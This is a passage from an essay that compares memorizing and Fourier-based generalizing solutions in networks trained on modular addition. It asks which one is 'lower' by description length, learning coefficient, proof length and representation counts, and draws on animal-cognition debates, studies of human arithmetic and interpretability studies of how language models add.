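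Liu and colleagues argue that the linear mapping number is a better measure of complexity than the weight norm. A network without nonlinear functions computes a single linear formula however many layers it has, so its linear mapping number is always 1, even though its weight norm could be any size.

They trained networks with three layers on 80% of the addition table for p = 31. Between memorization and generalization, the linear mapping number fell steadily, and it followed the held-out loss more closely than the weight norm did. This agrees with the compression results, but the fall appeared only when they measured from the first hidden layer to the output. Measured from the input encodings or the second hidden layer, the number levelled off soon after memorization. Untrained networks also had strong linear connections, since a network with random starting weights is close to linear. If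 fewer linear pieces made a solution lower, an untrained network could rank below one that had memorized the table, so the measure is useful only for comparing networks that already fit the training pairs.

In another task, a network had to compare two five-digit binary numbers and mark the positions where the digits differ. Its linear mapping number rose again after it had generalized, and the turning points were at about 15 and 20. Liu and colleagues interpret these values as three or four cases for each of the five positions, since a network can treat the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) as one case or as two. They did not check this interpretation by examining the network's mechanism, but if it is correct, the measure distinguishes between two generalizing solutions that give the same answers.

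### Flatness around a solution

The number of bits needed to describe a set of weights also depends on how precisely one has to state them. If the loss hardly changes when the weights move, a rough description is enough. The learning coefficient, λ, measures this kind of flatness.

Suppose a network has a single weight and its loss rises as the square of the weight's distance from its best value. For the loss to stay within a tolerance of 0.01 of its minimum, the weight must stay within 0.1 of its best value. For a tolerance of 0.0001, it must stay within 0.01. The acceptable range is proportional to the tolerance raised to the power 1/2, so λ = 1/2. If the loss rises as the fourth power of the distance, the acceptable distances for the same two tolerances are about 0.32 and 0.1, and λ = 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ.

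In a whole network, λ measures how fast the volume of acceptable weight settings shrinks as we tighten the tolerance. Each time we halve the tolerance, we need roughly λ more bits to specify an acceptable setting. Unlike the weight norm, λ doesn't change if we rescale a neuron's weights without changing the network's function.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, estimated λ for networks that use squaring in place of ReLU. They trained networks with 1,024 neurons on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. On average, λ rose to a peak after the networks had memorized the training pairs, then fell as accuracy on held-out pairs increased. The estimates used only training pairs, so the fall was not just another measure of held-out accuracy.

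The average curvature of the loss, a more familiar measure of flatness, tracked λ until the networks generalized. After that, λ kept falling while the curvature increased. Cullen and colleagues suggest that fewer independent directions still affected the loss, but that the loss rose more steeply along them. Whether a solution counts as "flatter" therefore depends on the measure, as it does with "smaller".

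The evidence that generalizing networks have the lower coefficient, λ, comes from the measurements. The formulas in the same paper do not produce that ranking by themselves. For p = 53 and 1,024 neurons, they give a λ of at most 27,136 for a memorizing network and 80,896 for a typical generalizing one. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the memorizing formula treats the first layer as frozen and counts only the output weights. Cullen and colleagues add that a trained network may in effect use fewer distinct neurons than it has, which would lower its coefficient. By their formula, the generalizing network would need to use no more than 343 distinct neurons to fall below the upper limit for memorizing.

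Those measurements depend on the network as well as the solution. Wider networks ended with a higher λ, even though networks of all widths learned to add. So a wide network that generalizes could rank above a narrow one that memorizes.

Estimating λ also requires judgment. Researchers start from the trained weights, take many small random steps nearby and record how the loss changes. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which includes a grokking experiment with p = 53, chose the settings for these steps by searching a grid of 25 combinations. The theory behind the coefficient concerns ideal statistical learning, and little of it applies directly to ordinary training. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested some of the theory's predictions on a grokking network and several simpler models. Some results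 matched known laws, but others departed from the theory.

### The length of a proof

The canon is a rule for choosing between explanations, so it may be more natural to measure the explanation than the function or the weights. But an explanation may be short because it leaves things out. "It adds the numbers using waves" is shorter than any program, but no one could use it to predict the network's errors. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by turning an explanation into a proof that a network has at least a certain accuracy. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof or a higher guaranteed accuracy.

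One study examined 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. You can prove a network's accuracy without understanding how it works by running it on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs, which takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

The networks give much more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that receives the most. Gross and colleagues used part of this explanation to check only inputs with at most three different numbers and draw conclusions about the rest. This took about 34 million (2²⁵) operations and guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3%. Proofs that relied on more of the explanation needed only about 2 million operations, but the best of them guaranteed just 70.2%. A proof has to assume the worst case for any part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover, and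 small errors in different parts can add up to a large possible error.

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied the method to networks that use the Pizza algorithm to add modulo 59. Earlier researchers had confirmed what the layer of neurons does by running it on all 3,481 pairs of inputs. Yip and colleagues count this as zero understanding of how the layer works, because the explanation is no more compact than the list of results.

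Their own explanation is that the neurons approximate the area under a curve. Each neuron at a given frequency contributes a thin rectangle, whose position depends on the neuron's phase and whose height depends on the two input numbers. The total area is close to a wave that peaks at the right answer. This explains why a neuron's outgoing phase is twice its incoming phase, and it gives an upper limit on the error for every pair of inputs. The limit can be calculated without checking each pair, in a number of steps proportional to the number of neurons.

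For the four key frequencies of their main network, Yip and colleagues guaranteed limits on the error of between 48% and 70% of the average size of the correct result. The actual errors were only 3% to 5%. The limits are informative, since an explanation that contributed nothing would not guarantee an error below 100%, but they are much too loose to account for the network's accuracy. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how the errors of neighboring rectangles cancel.

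*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which applies philosophy of science to interpretability, measures an explanation's simplicity by the efficiency of such a proof and notes that efficiency conflicts with accuracy. A researcher therefore has to decide how much accuracy an explanation must guarantee before asking which is simpler.

No one has published a comparable proof for a trained memorizer, and without an account of its mechanism, the only option is to run it on every training pair. The hand-built table is easier to check because one can read from each neuron's weights which pair it stores and which answer it gives, so a single pass through the neurons is enough. But a full table for modulus p needs p² neurons, so doubling the modulus makes the check four times as long. For the generalizing solution, in the analysis by Yip and colleagues, the work grows only in proportion to the number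 of neurons plus the modulus. For a large enough modulus, the generalizing solution therefore has the shorter proof.

Gross and colleagues approximate the length of a proof by the amount of computation needed to check it, not by the number of bits in its text, because the written argument is short by comparison. Their measure is closer to running time than to description length, although it counts the time needed to check a network on all inputs rather than the time the network takes to answer one question.

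### Short descriptions and fast answers

If "lower" means taking less time to answer, the memorizing solution can be lower. A stored table takes up more space than the Fourier algorithm, but it saves time because a computer can find the answer to 60 + 70 by going directly to entry 113 × 60 + 70. With five frequencies, the Fourier algorithm needs 20 multiplications to find the coordinates of the summed angles and another 1,130 to score the 113 possible answers.

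This advantage depends on the machine. A computer can jump to one entry in a table, but an ordinary neural network carries out all its multiplications for every input, so two networks of the same size take equally long, whichever solution they contain. The hand-built table, with one neuron per training pair, would do more arithmetic for each answer than Nanda and colleagues' much smaller network. On a computer, adding two numbers and taking the remainder is about as fast as looking up the answer, so only the Fourier algorithm is slow.

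The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length in bits. The Fourier algorithm's roughly 1,150 multiplications add only about 10 bits to its 640-bit program, while the list of training answers takes more than 26,000 bits. The list would rank lower only if the measure gave speed much more weight.

### When the generalizing solution is lower

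By description length, the generalizing solution is lower in the cases researchers usually study, with a modulus around 100 and thousands of training pairs. This result is most secure for the function, because the gap is too large for any ordinary choice of programming language to close. For the weights, it holds for networks that already fit their training pairs, provided the compression method can separate useful detail from noise. It does not establish whether the network is shorter than the table.

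The memorizing solution is lower when there are few answers to store, but the threshold depends on the description language. If the language has Python's remainder operation, the list of answers at p = 113 becomes the longer description after about ten answers. That is far below the critical dataset size, at which the two solutions need equally large weights. If the description has to specify the generalizing solution's waves, the list can still be shorter with more than a thousand answers. Description length agrees with the traditional ranking, which puts rote association lower, only if the table is very small or the language needs many bits to describe arithmetic.

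## Lower as having fewer representations

A representation is any part or pattern in a network that stands for something about the input or the answer, such as a neuron that fires for one pair or two coordinates that give a number's angle. Counting representations is close to a reading of the canon that Halina describes, on which the lower explanation has the fewest cognitive processes. The ranking can reverse depending on what we count as one representation, although counting seems more straightforward than measuring description length because it needs no coding language.

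### What to count

The table below gives several counts for p = 113 and about 3,830 training pairs. The Fourier column describes the main network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed. The other column describes the hand-built lookup table, because nobody has worked out what a trained memorizer represents.

| What we count | Lookup table | Fourier circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Stored pairs | 3,830 | 0 |
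| Stored single numbers | 0 | 113 |
| Frequencies | 56 | 5 |
| Directions read by the output layer | 113 | 10 |
| Neurons | 3,830 | 433 of 512 fitted by a single frequency |
| Kinds of representation | 1 | 3 |

A direction is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. The output layer of the Fourier network uses only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. In the lookup table, every answer has its own set of neurons, so the output layer needs 113 directions.

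The lookup table has one kind of representation, an association between a pair and an answer. The Fourier circuit has three: the angles of the two numbers, the products of their sines and cosines, and the summed angle. One could argue that the angle of a number and the angle of a sum are the same kind, which would leave two. The Pizza variant replaces the Clock's products with midpoints, so it also has three.

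The Fourier circuit has the smaller count in most of the rows that count items, but the row for neurons is the least reliable. A memorizing solution in Nanda and colleagues' network could use at most 512 neurons and might use fewer than 433.

Even within the Fourier circuit, the number of representations depends on the level at which we count them. The logits contain 20 significant components, because each of the five frequencies has four products of a sine or cosine of one number with a sine or cosine of the other. Frequency 14 has 44 neurons, and none of them represents the summed angle by itself. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the parts of the neurons' outputs that match the cosine or sine of a summed angle, the loss fell by 77%. This is a good reason to count ten representations at this stage, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, instead of 433 neurons, since the network adds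 better without whatever else the neurons compute.

### One algorithm on 154 or 254 neurons

The number of neurons that carry the Fourier algorithm also depends on the learning rule, the procedure that turns a network's errors into changes to its weights. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager and colleagues trained networks with two layers of 256 neurons on 60% of the addition table for p = 31, or about 577 pairs. They compared networks that had the same training pairs and starting weights but different learning rules.

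They measured how widely a circuit is spread with the participation ratio. If n neurons have outgoing weights with norms a₁ to aₙ, the ratio is

(a₁ + … + aₙ)² / (n × (a₁² + … + aₙ²)).

Multiplying this by n gives the effective number of neurons. If four neurons each have a norm of 1, the effective number is 16/4 = 4. If the norms are 3, 1, 1 and 1, it is 36/12 = 3. If only one norm is above zero, the effective number is 1.

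Under a standard learning rule, the first layer had about 154 effective neurons out of 256. About 84 neurons were nearly unused, with outgoing weights less than a tenth of the layer's average. Weight decay shrinks all the neurons, but some get much more credit (a larger training signal) than others, so those with little credit end up nearly unused. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the signals to give every neuron in the layer equal credit, without changing any signal's direction, the effective number rose to about 254.

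The training loss and the weight norm stayed within a few percent of their previous values, and accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. The two circuits therefore have nearly the same weight norm, but one has 65% more effective neurons. The count can also change within a single network. When the researchers let a network grok under the standard rule and then switched to equal credit, the effective number of neurons passed 243 within 300 epochs, while accuracy on held-out pairs stayed above 98%.

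A neuron's outgoing weights are an imperfect guide to its contribution, because larger incoming weights can make up for smaller outgoing ones. Sager and colleagues therefore tried two other measures. One multiplies each neuron's outgoing norm by its average activity, and the other is the change in the right answer's logit when they remove the neuron. The first gives an effective number of neurons of about 88 under the standard rule and 208 with equal credit. The second gives 108 and 205. Equal credit spreads the circuit over more neurons on all three measures, but the number of neurons in the standard circuit varies considerably with the measure used.

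The two circuits share an algorithm in the sense that both add with waves, but they differ in more than the number of neurons. Sager and colleagues fitted the Fourier formula to each network's logits, and the fitted waves alone gave the right answer for every held-out pair. However, the waves accounted for only 57% of the variation in the logits under the standard rule and 42% with equal credit, compared with 95% in the network of Nanda and colleagues. The spread-out circuit also relies on more frequencies. With only the eight strongest of the 15 possible frequencies, the standard network got 97% of held-out pairs right and the equal-credit network got 86%.

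Each circuit has practical advantages. Removing neurons one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal hurt accuracy most, brought the standard network below 50% accuracy after 23 neurons and the spread-out network after 61. The standard network did better when the neurons with the smallest outgoing weights were removed first. It stayed above 90% accuracy until 62% of its neurons were gone, while the spread-out network could lose only 20%. The standard network's spare neurons also help it learn something new. It learned subtraction in 640 epochs, whereas the spread-out network took 1,540, slightly longer than a network starting from scratch.

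The number of neurons still depends on the learning rule if we count only those that a circuit can't do without. In networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, both rules led to 99.8% accuracy, so the small difference in accuracy between the narrower networks was no longer a factor. Sager and colleagues then removed as many neurons as they could while keeping accuracy at 95%. This left between 33 and 98 neurons under the standard rule and between 138 and 229 with equal credit.

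In an ordinary run, the effective number fell from about 255 when the network first fitted its training pairs to between about 150 and 170 when it reached 95% accuracy on held-out pairs. By this count, the generalizing solution is lower. But an untrained network also has an effective number close to 256, because its random outgoing weights all have similar norms, so the high count during memorization may have little to do with how the network memorizes. With equal credit, the finished generalizing circuit has about as many effective neurons as the memorizing network had, so that count doesn't distinguish the two solutions.

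The same caution applies to the sparse parity task. Merrill and colleagues found that six or eight neurons replaced a large, dense subnetwork, but Sager and colleagues found that equal credit spreads out circuits on this task too, so the small number of neurons may partly reflect the learning rule.

### When a network uses every frequency

Some networks use all 56 frequencies, although frequencies look like a better unit to count when a network uses only five. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, studied networks with one layer of neurons that square their input. The margin of such a network is the smallest lead, across all input pairs, that the right answer's logit has over the highest wrong one. They proved that if the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, then in every solution with the largest possible margin for a given size of weights,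 each neuron that contributes uses a single frequency and every frequency has at least one neuron. For p = 113, the result applies to networks with at least 448 neurons, and these solutions use all 56 frequencies.

*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the theorem to sums of several numbers. Each neuron still uses one frequency and the network still uses every frequency, but the proof requires four times as many neurons for each additional number. For p = 113, it requires 448 neurons for two numbers, 1,792 for three and 7,168 for four.

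A calculation suggests why using every frequency helps. With five equally strong waves at p = 113, the right answer leads its closest competitor by about 0.48 per wave. With all 56, the right answer scores 56, while for wrong answers the waves almost cancel, giving each a score of −0.5. The lead is then 1.01 per wave, so spreading the same total amplitude across every frequency more than doubles the lead.

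Whether this is worth doing depends on how much spreading the waves out increases the network's measured size, which varies with the architecture. Suppose one squaring neuron contributes a logit of 1. Its output grows with the cube of its weights, so eight neurons with weights half as large can together contribute the same logit. Morwani and colleagues measure a network's size by summing the cubes of its neurons' norms. Each small neuron then counts for one eighth of the large one, so spreading the output over eight neurons leaves the total unchanged. The ordinary weight norm sums squares instead, so each small neuron counts for a quarter of the large one, and the eight together have twice its squared weight.

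Ordinary weight decay is therefore likely to favor fewer frequencies in networks whose logits grow with the cube of the weights or faster. A transformer is probably such a network, since each frequency needs its own place in the stored table of numbers as well as its own neurons. If the logits grow with the cube, five equally strong frequencies give a lead about 1.6 times as large as all 56 do for the same total squared weight. This roughly explains why the transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained used only three to five frequencies. The theorem also concerns the best possible solution for the complete addition table when the penalty on weights is vanishingly small, whereas their networks were trained on 30% of the addition table with a substantial penalty.

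The theorem creates two problems for ranking solutions by their number of frequencies. First, a generalizing network that uses all 56 frequencies has as many as the lookup table, so the two tie. Second, in the networks that Morwani and colleagues studied, the circuit that needs the smallest weights, by their measure, uses the most frequencies. They note that other circuits fit every pair without any single-frequency neurons, but with smaller margins.

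### Thirst as an inner variable

Animal psychologists have long argued that adding a representation can make an explanation simpler. Neal Miller illustrated this in 1959 with thirst. Depriving a rat of water, feeding it dry food or injecting it with salt solution makes it press a bar more often for water, drink more, and tolerate more bitter quinine in the water before it stops drinking. An explanation that links each cause directly to each effect needs 3 × 3 = 9 links. If each cause produces thirst and thirst produces each effect, the explanation needs only 3 + 3 = 6.

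Thirst is an intervening variable, an inner state that stands between causes and effects. With n causes and m effects, it replaces n × m links with n + m. With two of each, both explanations need four links, but the reduction grows with the number of causes and effects.

Andrew Whiten brought this argument into the debate over whether chimpanzees understand what others see or know. His chapter *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?*, first printed in 1996, contrasts an animal that recognizes states of mind with one that recognizes only patterns of behavior. According to Hoffman's *A Reading of Andrew Whiten's When Does Smart Behavior-Reading Become Mind-Reading* (2003), Whiten concedes that a behavioral explanation is always available. But as the network of stimuli and responses becomes more complex, an explanation with mental states as intervening variables becomes more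 economical.

The best-known evidence comes from experiments by Hare, Call and Tomasello, in which a low-ranking chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for food. The low-ranking animal tended to go for food that an opaque barrier hid from the dominant, but had no such preference when the barrier was transparent. Fitzpatrick, in *The Primate Mindreading Controversy*, describes how both sides appealed to simplicity. Tomasello and Call argued that one understanding of seeing could explain results that would otherwise need a different learned rule for each experiment. Povinelli and Vonk replied that an animal can only infer what another sees from cues such as barriers and posture, so it has to represent those cues anyway, and a belief about seeing is one more representation. Fitzpatrick concludes that the two sides measured simplicity differently, by the unity of the explanation and by the number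 of mental representations, and that these measures favor opposite sides.

In *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, the philosopher Elliott Sober quantifies the dispute by counting adjustable parameters, the values that researchers fit to data. One of his models gives the chimpanzee separate beliefs about opaque barriers, transparent barriers and whether the dominant chimpanzee was present. It has two probabilities for each belief, or six in total. The other model gives the chimpanzee a single belief about whether the dominant saw the food, and has only two. The Akaike information criterion, a standard score for predicting new data, takes the logarithm of the probability that a fitted model gives to the data and subtracts one for each parameter. The six-parameter model therefore scores higher only if its log-probability is greater by more than four.

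Sober points out that Morgan's canon concerns the kinds of parameters a model has, not how many it has, so it favors the model without beliefs about seeing even if that model has more parameters. He thinks researchers should stop fixating on "higher" and "lower" and accept a higher-level state when it reduces the total number of parameters.

An inner variable need not be mental, though. Andrews (2016) replies to Sober in *Snipping or Editing?* that a chimpanzee could group the same situations under a concept of detection. Detecting something only means responding to whether it is there, as litmus paper does. Explaining the chimpanzee's behavior as avoiding detection would be just as unified as explaining it by an understanding of seeing. If Andrews is right, counting inner variables doesn't measure how sophisticated they are.

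### From one angle to five

The summed angle looks like an intervening variable in Miller's sense, because many pairs lead to the same summed angle, which affects the logits of all 113 answers.

Suppose we treat each of the 12,769 pairs as a cause and each of the 113 logits as an effect. Connecting every pair directly to every logit takes 1,442,897 links. At a single frequency, the summed angle has two coordinates, so each pair needs two links to the angle and the angle needs two links to each logit. That makes 2 × (12,769 + 113) = 25,764 links. Five angles have ten coordinates and need 128,820 links, about an eleventh of the direct total. Using all 56 frequencies takes 1,442,784 links, only 113 fewer than connecting the pairs directly to the logits.

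The analogy therefore still holds with five angles instead of one, but only because there are so many pairs and answers. If Miller had needed five kinds of thirst, each with the same three causes and three effects, his explanation would have had 30 links, compared with nine if each cause were linked directly to each effect.

One could also count the five angles as one variable. When p is prime, each angle is enough to identify the sum if the network represents it exactly. The other four repeat the same information as a safeguard against small errors, so the network uses five variables to represent one quantity. This doesn't hold for every modulus. With a modulus of 66, the angle at frequency 6 gives only the remainder of the sum after division by 11, so sums of 2 and 13 have the same angle. Different angles can then carry different information, which weakens the comparison with a single state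 like thirst.

A bigger difficulty is that a lookup table leaves out most of the direct links. In Miller's example, every cause influences every effect, but a table needs to connect each pair of numbers only to its right answer. That takes 12,769 links, about half as many as a single summed angle needs, so treating the sum as an inner variable saves nothing. The Fourier circuit saves storage by handling the two numbers separately, so it can store the coordinates of 113 numbers instead of the answers to thousands of pairs. The thirst example has no similar saving, because dry food and salt injections each cause thirst on their own.

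The number of inner variables in the memorizing solution depends on what we count as the stimulus. If the stimulus is the whole pair of numbers, memorizing links it directly to a response and has no inner variables, while the Fourier circuit has at least one. If each number is a separate stimulus, the network has to combine the two before it can produce an answer. In the hand-built table, each neuron does this for one pair, so there are 3,830 inner variables. Psychologists who describe rote learning as a link between stimulus and response treat the whole pair as the stimulus, but treating the numbers as separate stimuli better fits a network that receives two symbols.

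With animals, researchers have to infer such variables from behavior. *Black box inference* (1998) proposes a procedure for testing a model with intervening variables against one without them. Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, distinguishes two situations. If one stimulus leads to one response, removing an inner variable between them changes nothing observable. If it leads to two responses, researchers may be able to tell from the data whether the responses share an inner variable, because a shared variable can make them vary together even when the stimulus stays the same.

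A trained network normally gives the same output each time it receives the same pair, so researchers have to alter the network to make that output vary. When they delete one key frequency, the logits of all 113 answers change together in a wave pattern. We would expect this if the answers share an inner variable, and it is more direct evidence than anyone has for a chimpanzee's belief about seeing.

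The number of links matters to the learner as well as to the researcher. *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models* (2015) applies statistical model selection to the chimpanzee's own model of behavior and finds that models that include mental states have an adaptive advantage. A grokked network has a similar advantage on held-out pairs.

### Counting items and counting kinds

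The generalizing solution is lower by number of stored items at the usual training sizes, because it stores 113 numbers while the memorizing solution stores about 3,830 pairs. The memorizing solution would store fewer items if there were fewer than 113 training pairs. The generalizing solution's output layer also reads fewer directions, ten instead of 113. Counting frequencies usually gives the same ranking but can produce a tie. Counting neurons can't rank the solutions because the number depends too much on the learning rule.

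The memorizing solution is lower if we count kinds of representation, because it has one and the generalizing solution has two or three. It is also lower if we count inner variables and treat each pair as a single stimulus. These rankings match the traditional one, and they don't change as the training set grows, because a longer list of associations still contains only associations. Sober reads the canon as concerning the kinds of representation, not their number. On his reading, the memorizing solution is also lower if associations are a lower kind of representation than angles, but we would need a reason other than a count to rank them that way.

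## Lower as less human-like

Apart from any count, associations might rank below angles because they are less human-like. Some readers understand the canon in this way, as a guard against anthropomorphism. Buckner's *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences* presents it as the remedy that comparative psychologists have recommended since their field began. In practice, he writes, "lower" processes usually include reflexes, instincts and simple associative learning, and researchers look for a task that an animal could not solve by any of these.

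However, people also have reflexes and learn by association, so these processes are not less human-like in every sense. Two processes can also be alike in one way and different in another. For example, a calculator gives the same answer to 9 + 5 as a person but works in binary. We can compare a network with a person by its answers and errors, the steps that produce them, how it changes with practice, or whether it grasps the rule. Each comparison depends on how people add, which psychologists disagree about.

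### How people add

Psychologists have long assumed that adults know the sums of single digits by heart. *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) gives the usual account, in which children begin by counting, which is slow but reliable. With experience they learn the sums by rote, and eventually they rely on memory and rearrange harder problems so that they can recall the parts.

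People take longer and make more errors as the numbers get larger, even in simple sums. This problem-size effect is easy to explain if they count, since 4 + 3 takes more steps than 4 + 1. If they recall the answers, larger sums must be harder to retrieve, perhaps because people practise them less. In *On the problem-size effect in small additions*, Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013) used the effect to ask whether researchers had been right to discard counting. They proposed that adults still count when they add small numbers, but quickly and automatically.

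Chen and Campbell (2018) reviewed the evidence and saw no reason to abandon the recall account. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020) replied in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting procedures?* that the review reached some of its conclusions by excluding problems that a proper test needs to include.

*Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development*, a brain-imaging study, notes that people report fewer slow, deliberate calculations as they gain experience. These reports don't settle whether memory or an automatic procedure has replaced the calculations. The study found that the response to problem size in a region of the parietal lobe grows with age for very small sums. If recall had replaced counting, we might expect this response to shrink.

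The networks in these experiments learn addition modulo 113. To add 60 and 70, most people would probably calculate 130 and then subtract 113 to get 17. Neither of the networks' solutions works this way. The memorizing solution never calculates 130, and the Fourier algorithm doesn't need to because its angles wrap around automatically.

### From counting to recall

When a network groks, it goes from memorized answers to an algorithm. Logan's instance theory describes people going the other way. In this theory, a beginner starts with an algorithm that is good enough for the task, such as counting. Each time they attend to a problem, memory stores a separate record of the encounter, called an instance. When the same problem comes up again, the algorithm races against the stored instances, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer.

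Performance can improve even if neither counting nor recall gets faster, because with more instances in the race, one of them is more likely to be quick. In Logan's simulations, the algorithm won 21% of the races after 16 encounters with a problem and 16% after 32. The theory predicts that most of the improvement comes early, with the average response time after N encounters following the curve a + bN⁻ᶜ, where a is the fastest possible time, b is the time that practice can save and c is the rate of learning.

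Logan tested the theory with alphabet arithmetic, in which A + 2 = C because C is two letters after A. Participants judged whether such equations were true. Each participant practised adding the numbers 2 to 5 to ten letters from one half of the alphabet. Every combination appeared in a true equation and in a false one whose answer was only one letter off, which made 80 problems. Participants saw each problem six times in each of 12 sessions, or 72 times altogether.

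Beginners typically said that they counted through the alphabet, and their response times matched. They needed about one second plus 400 to 500 milliseconds for every letter they counted. By the twelfth session, the extra time per letter was close to zero, as we would expect if they now recalled the answers. For true equations in which the added number was 2, Logan's fitted curve falls from about 2.4 seconds on the first encounter to 0.9 seconds on the last.

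In a thirteenth session, participants switched to the half of the alphabet that they hadn't practised. Their response times rose substantially, and each letter again added about 400 milliseconds. This resembles a test on held-out pairs. The participants had learned answers to particular problems and went back to counting when those answers didn't help, but a network with only a memorizing solution has no other method to fall back on.

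The curve fitted poorly when the added number was 5. Response times began to fall faster after about 24 encounters, and several participants said that they had deliberately memorized these problems because they were the hardest. Gordon Logan, who tried the task himself, remembered G + 5 = L by his initials. This is still a shift from an algorithm to memory, but the strict version of the theory does not allow for a change of strategy partway through.

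In two experiments published in 1997, Rickard also found that people doing similar tasks had shifted completely to memory by about the 60th encounter with each problem. Their learning was again highly specific to the problems they had practised. But the predicted curve held only within each strategy, and Rickard concluded that the results do not support the instance theory. The shift to recall therefore has better support than Logan's explanation of it.

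Even the shift from counting to retrieval is disputed. Thevenot, Dewi and colleagues argue in *Scrutinizing Patterns of Solution Times in Alphabet-arithmetic Tasks Favors Counting over Retrieval Models* that people continue to count. If the added time per letter shrinks without reaching zero, faster counting could explain the change. Logan's thirteenth session seems to be evidence against this explanation, since people who had learned to count faster should have stayed fast on new letters. But they might have become faster only in the half of the alphabet they had practised.

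### Comparing the two solutions with people

The memorizing solution gives less human-like answers than the generalizing solution. A person who can add gets unfamiliar sums right, and so does a network with the generalizing solution.

Both solutions make different errors from people. People make more errors as the numbers get larger (the problem-size effect), but the network receives numbers as unrelated symbols, so its inputs don't encode their size. The generalizing solution's errors depend on its variant. When Zhong and colleagues left a network with only one of its circles, the Pizza variant's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the two inputs, while the Clock variant's accuracy didn't depend on the difference.

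If adults recall small sums, the memorizing solution's steps are more like theirs, because it also goes from a pair of numbers to an answer without calculating anything in between. But the resemblance is loose, because in Logan's theory people store a separate memory of every encounter with a problem. He contrasts this with strength theories, in which practice strengthens a single connection between a problem and its answer.

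To test the difference, Logan showed participants strings of letters, some of them many times. One group always decided whether a string was a word, while another alternated between deciding whether it was a word and whether it was pronounceable. The alternating group benefited less from repetition, but both groups later estimated about equally well how often each string had appeared. Logan takes this as evidence that participants had stored each encounter separately, because conflicting answers should have weakened a connection and made it a poor guide to frequency.

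A memorizing network works more like the memory that strength theories describe. It adjusts the same weights at every step and keeps no separate record of each time it trained on a pair. So even if people and networks both memorize, they may do so by different mechanisms.

The Clock seems to be the most human-like version of the generalizing solution. Zhong and colleagues compare it to working out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 will end at 1, a method they say is familiar to anyone who can read a clock. They call the Pizza "less intuitive". If the less human-like solution is lower, the Pizza would rank below the Clock, although both give the same answers.

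This ranking relies on a superficial resemblance. People don't multiply sines and cosines to read a clock, and a clock face puts consecutive hours next to each other. But in the main network of Nanda and colleagues, the circle for frequency 14 places consecutive numbers about 45 degrees apart, and the network needs four more circles to get a clear answer. "Intuitive" also describes how easily a researcher can follow an algorithm, not whether people use it. Since Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the circuits of supposed Clock and Pizza networks hardly differ, the more human-like label may not identify a different mechanism.

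How people change with practice is also a poor guide to the ranking. Logan's participants could count and knew the alphabet before the first session, whereas a new network has random weights and has to build any algorithm from its training pairs. Ungrokking, which Varma and colleagues found, is a closer parallel to Logan's experiment. Networks that can already add come to rely on memory after further training on a small part of the table, but unlike Logan's participants, they don't keep the algorithm as a fallback.

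The generalizing solution has a better claim to grasping the rule than the memorizing solution, since it applies the rule correctly to new pairs. But a person who understands modular addition can also switch the modulus from 113 to 107 without practice, explain why 113 counts as 0, and notice when an answer can't be right. The Fourier circuit can do none of these. Its weights store the positions of 113 numbers on circles, and a new modulus would require new positions. The circuit implements the rule for only one modulus, which is less than a person's grasp of it.

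### How language models add

Researchers have looked inside several language models and found mixed evidence on whether they add numbers in more human-like ways than a small network trained only on a table. One might expect them to, because they learn from text that people wrote.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with six to eight billion weights on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got between 77% and 98% of the sums right. The models represent each number by its position along a line and on four circles, which repeat after 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle that repeats after 10 gives the last digit, and the one that repeats after 2 shows whether the number is odd or even. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a helix and conclude that the models add by the Clock algorithm, which turns the helices of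 the two numbers into the helix of their sum.

To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers gave one model, GPT-J, a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal representation of that number with a helix fitted to the right one. This raised the correct answer's logit by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they inserted the model's complete representation of the right number and 3.1 when they inserted a fit without waves. The helix worked less well on some other tasks, including multiplication, so the models probably also represent numbers in other ways.

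The circles in the language models have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which reflect human notation because they suit numbers written in base ten. The small networks' key frequencies have no such connection and differ from one run to the next. But adding by rotating around circles is no more human-like in a language model than in a small network.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes arithmetic in language models quite differently, although Kantamneni and Tegmark also studied two of its four models. Nikankin and colleagues found that most of the important neurons respond to a simple pattern and slightly raise the logits of answers that fit it. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. For 226 − 68, it raises the logits of all the answers in that range, and other neurons narrow them down to 158. About 200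 neurons (1.5%) in each relevant layer were enough to account for most of the model's performance. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the top neurons into types of pattern, and they conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a robust algorithm nor memorization.

The "bag of heuristics" and helix accounts may be compatible, since the first describes what single neurons do and the second describes what many neurons represent together. For example, a neuron that responds when both numbers are odd follows a rule of thumb, but its response is also a wave that repeats every two numbers. Under either account, it is hard to say whether the mechanism is human-like, because people use rules of thumb too, but don't usually add two numbers by combining dozens of them at once.

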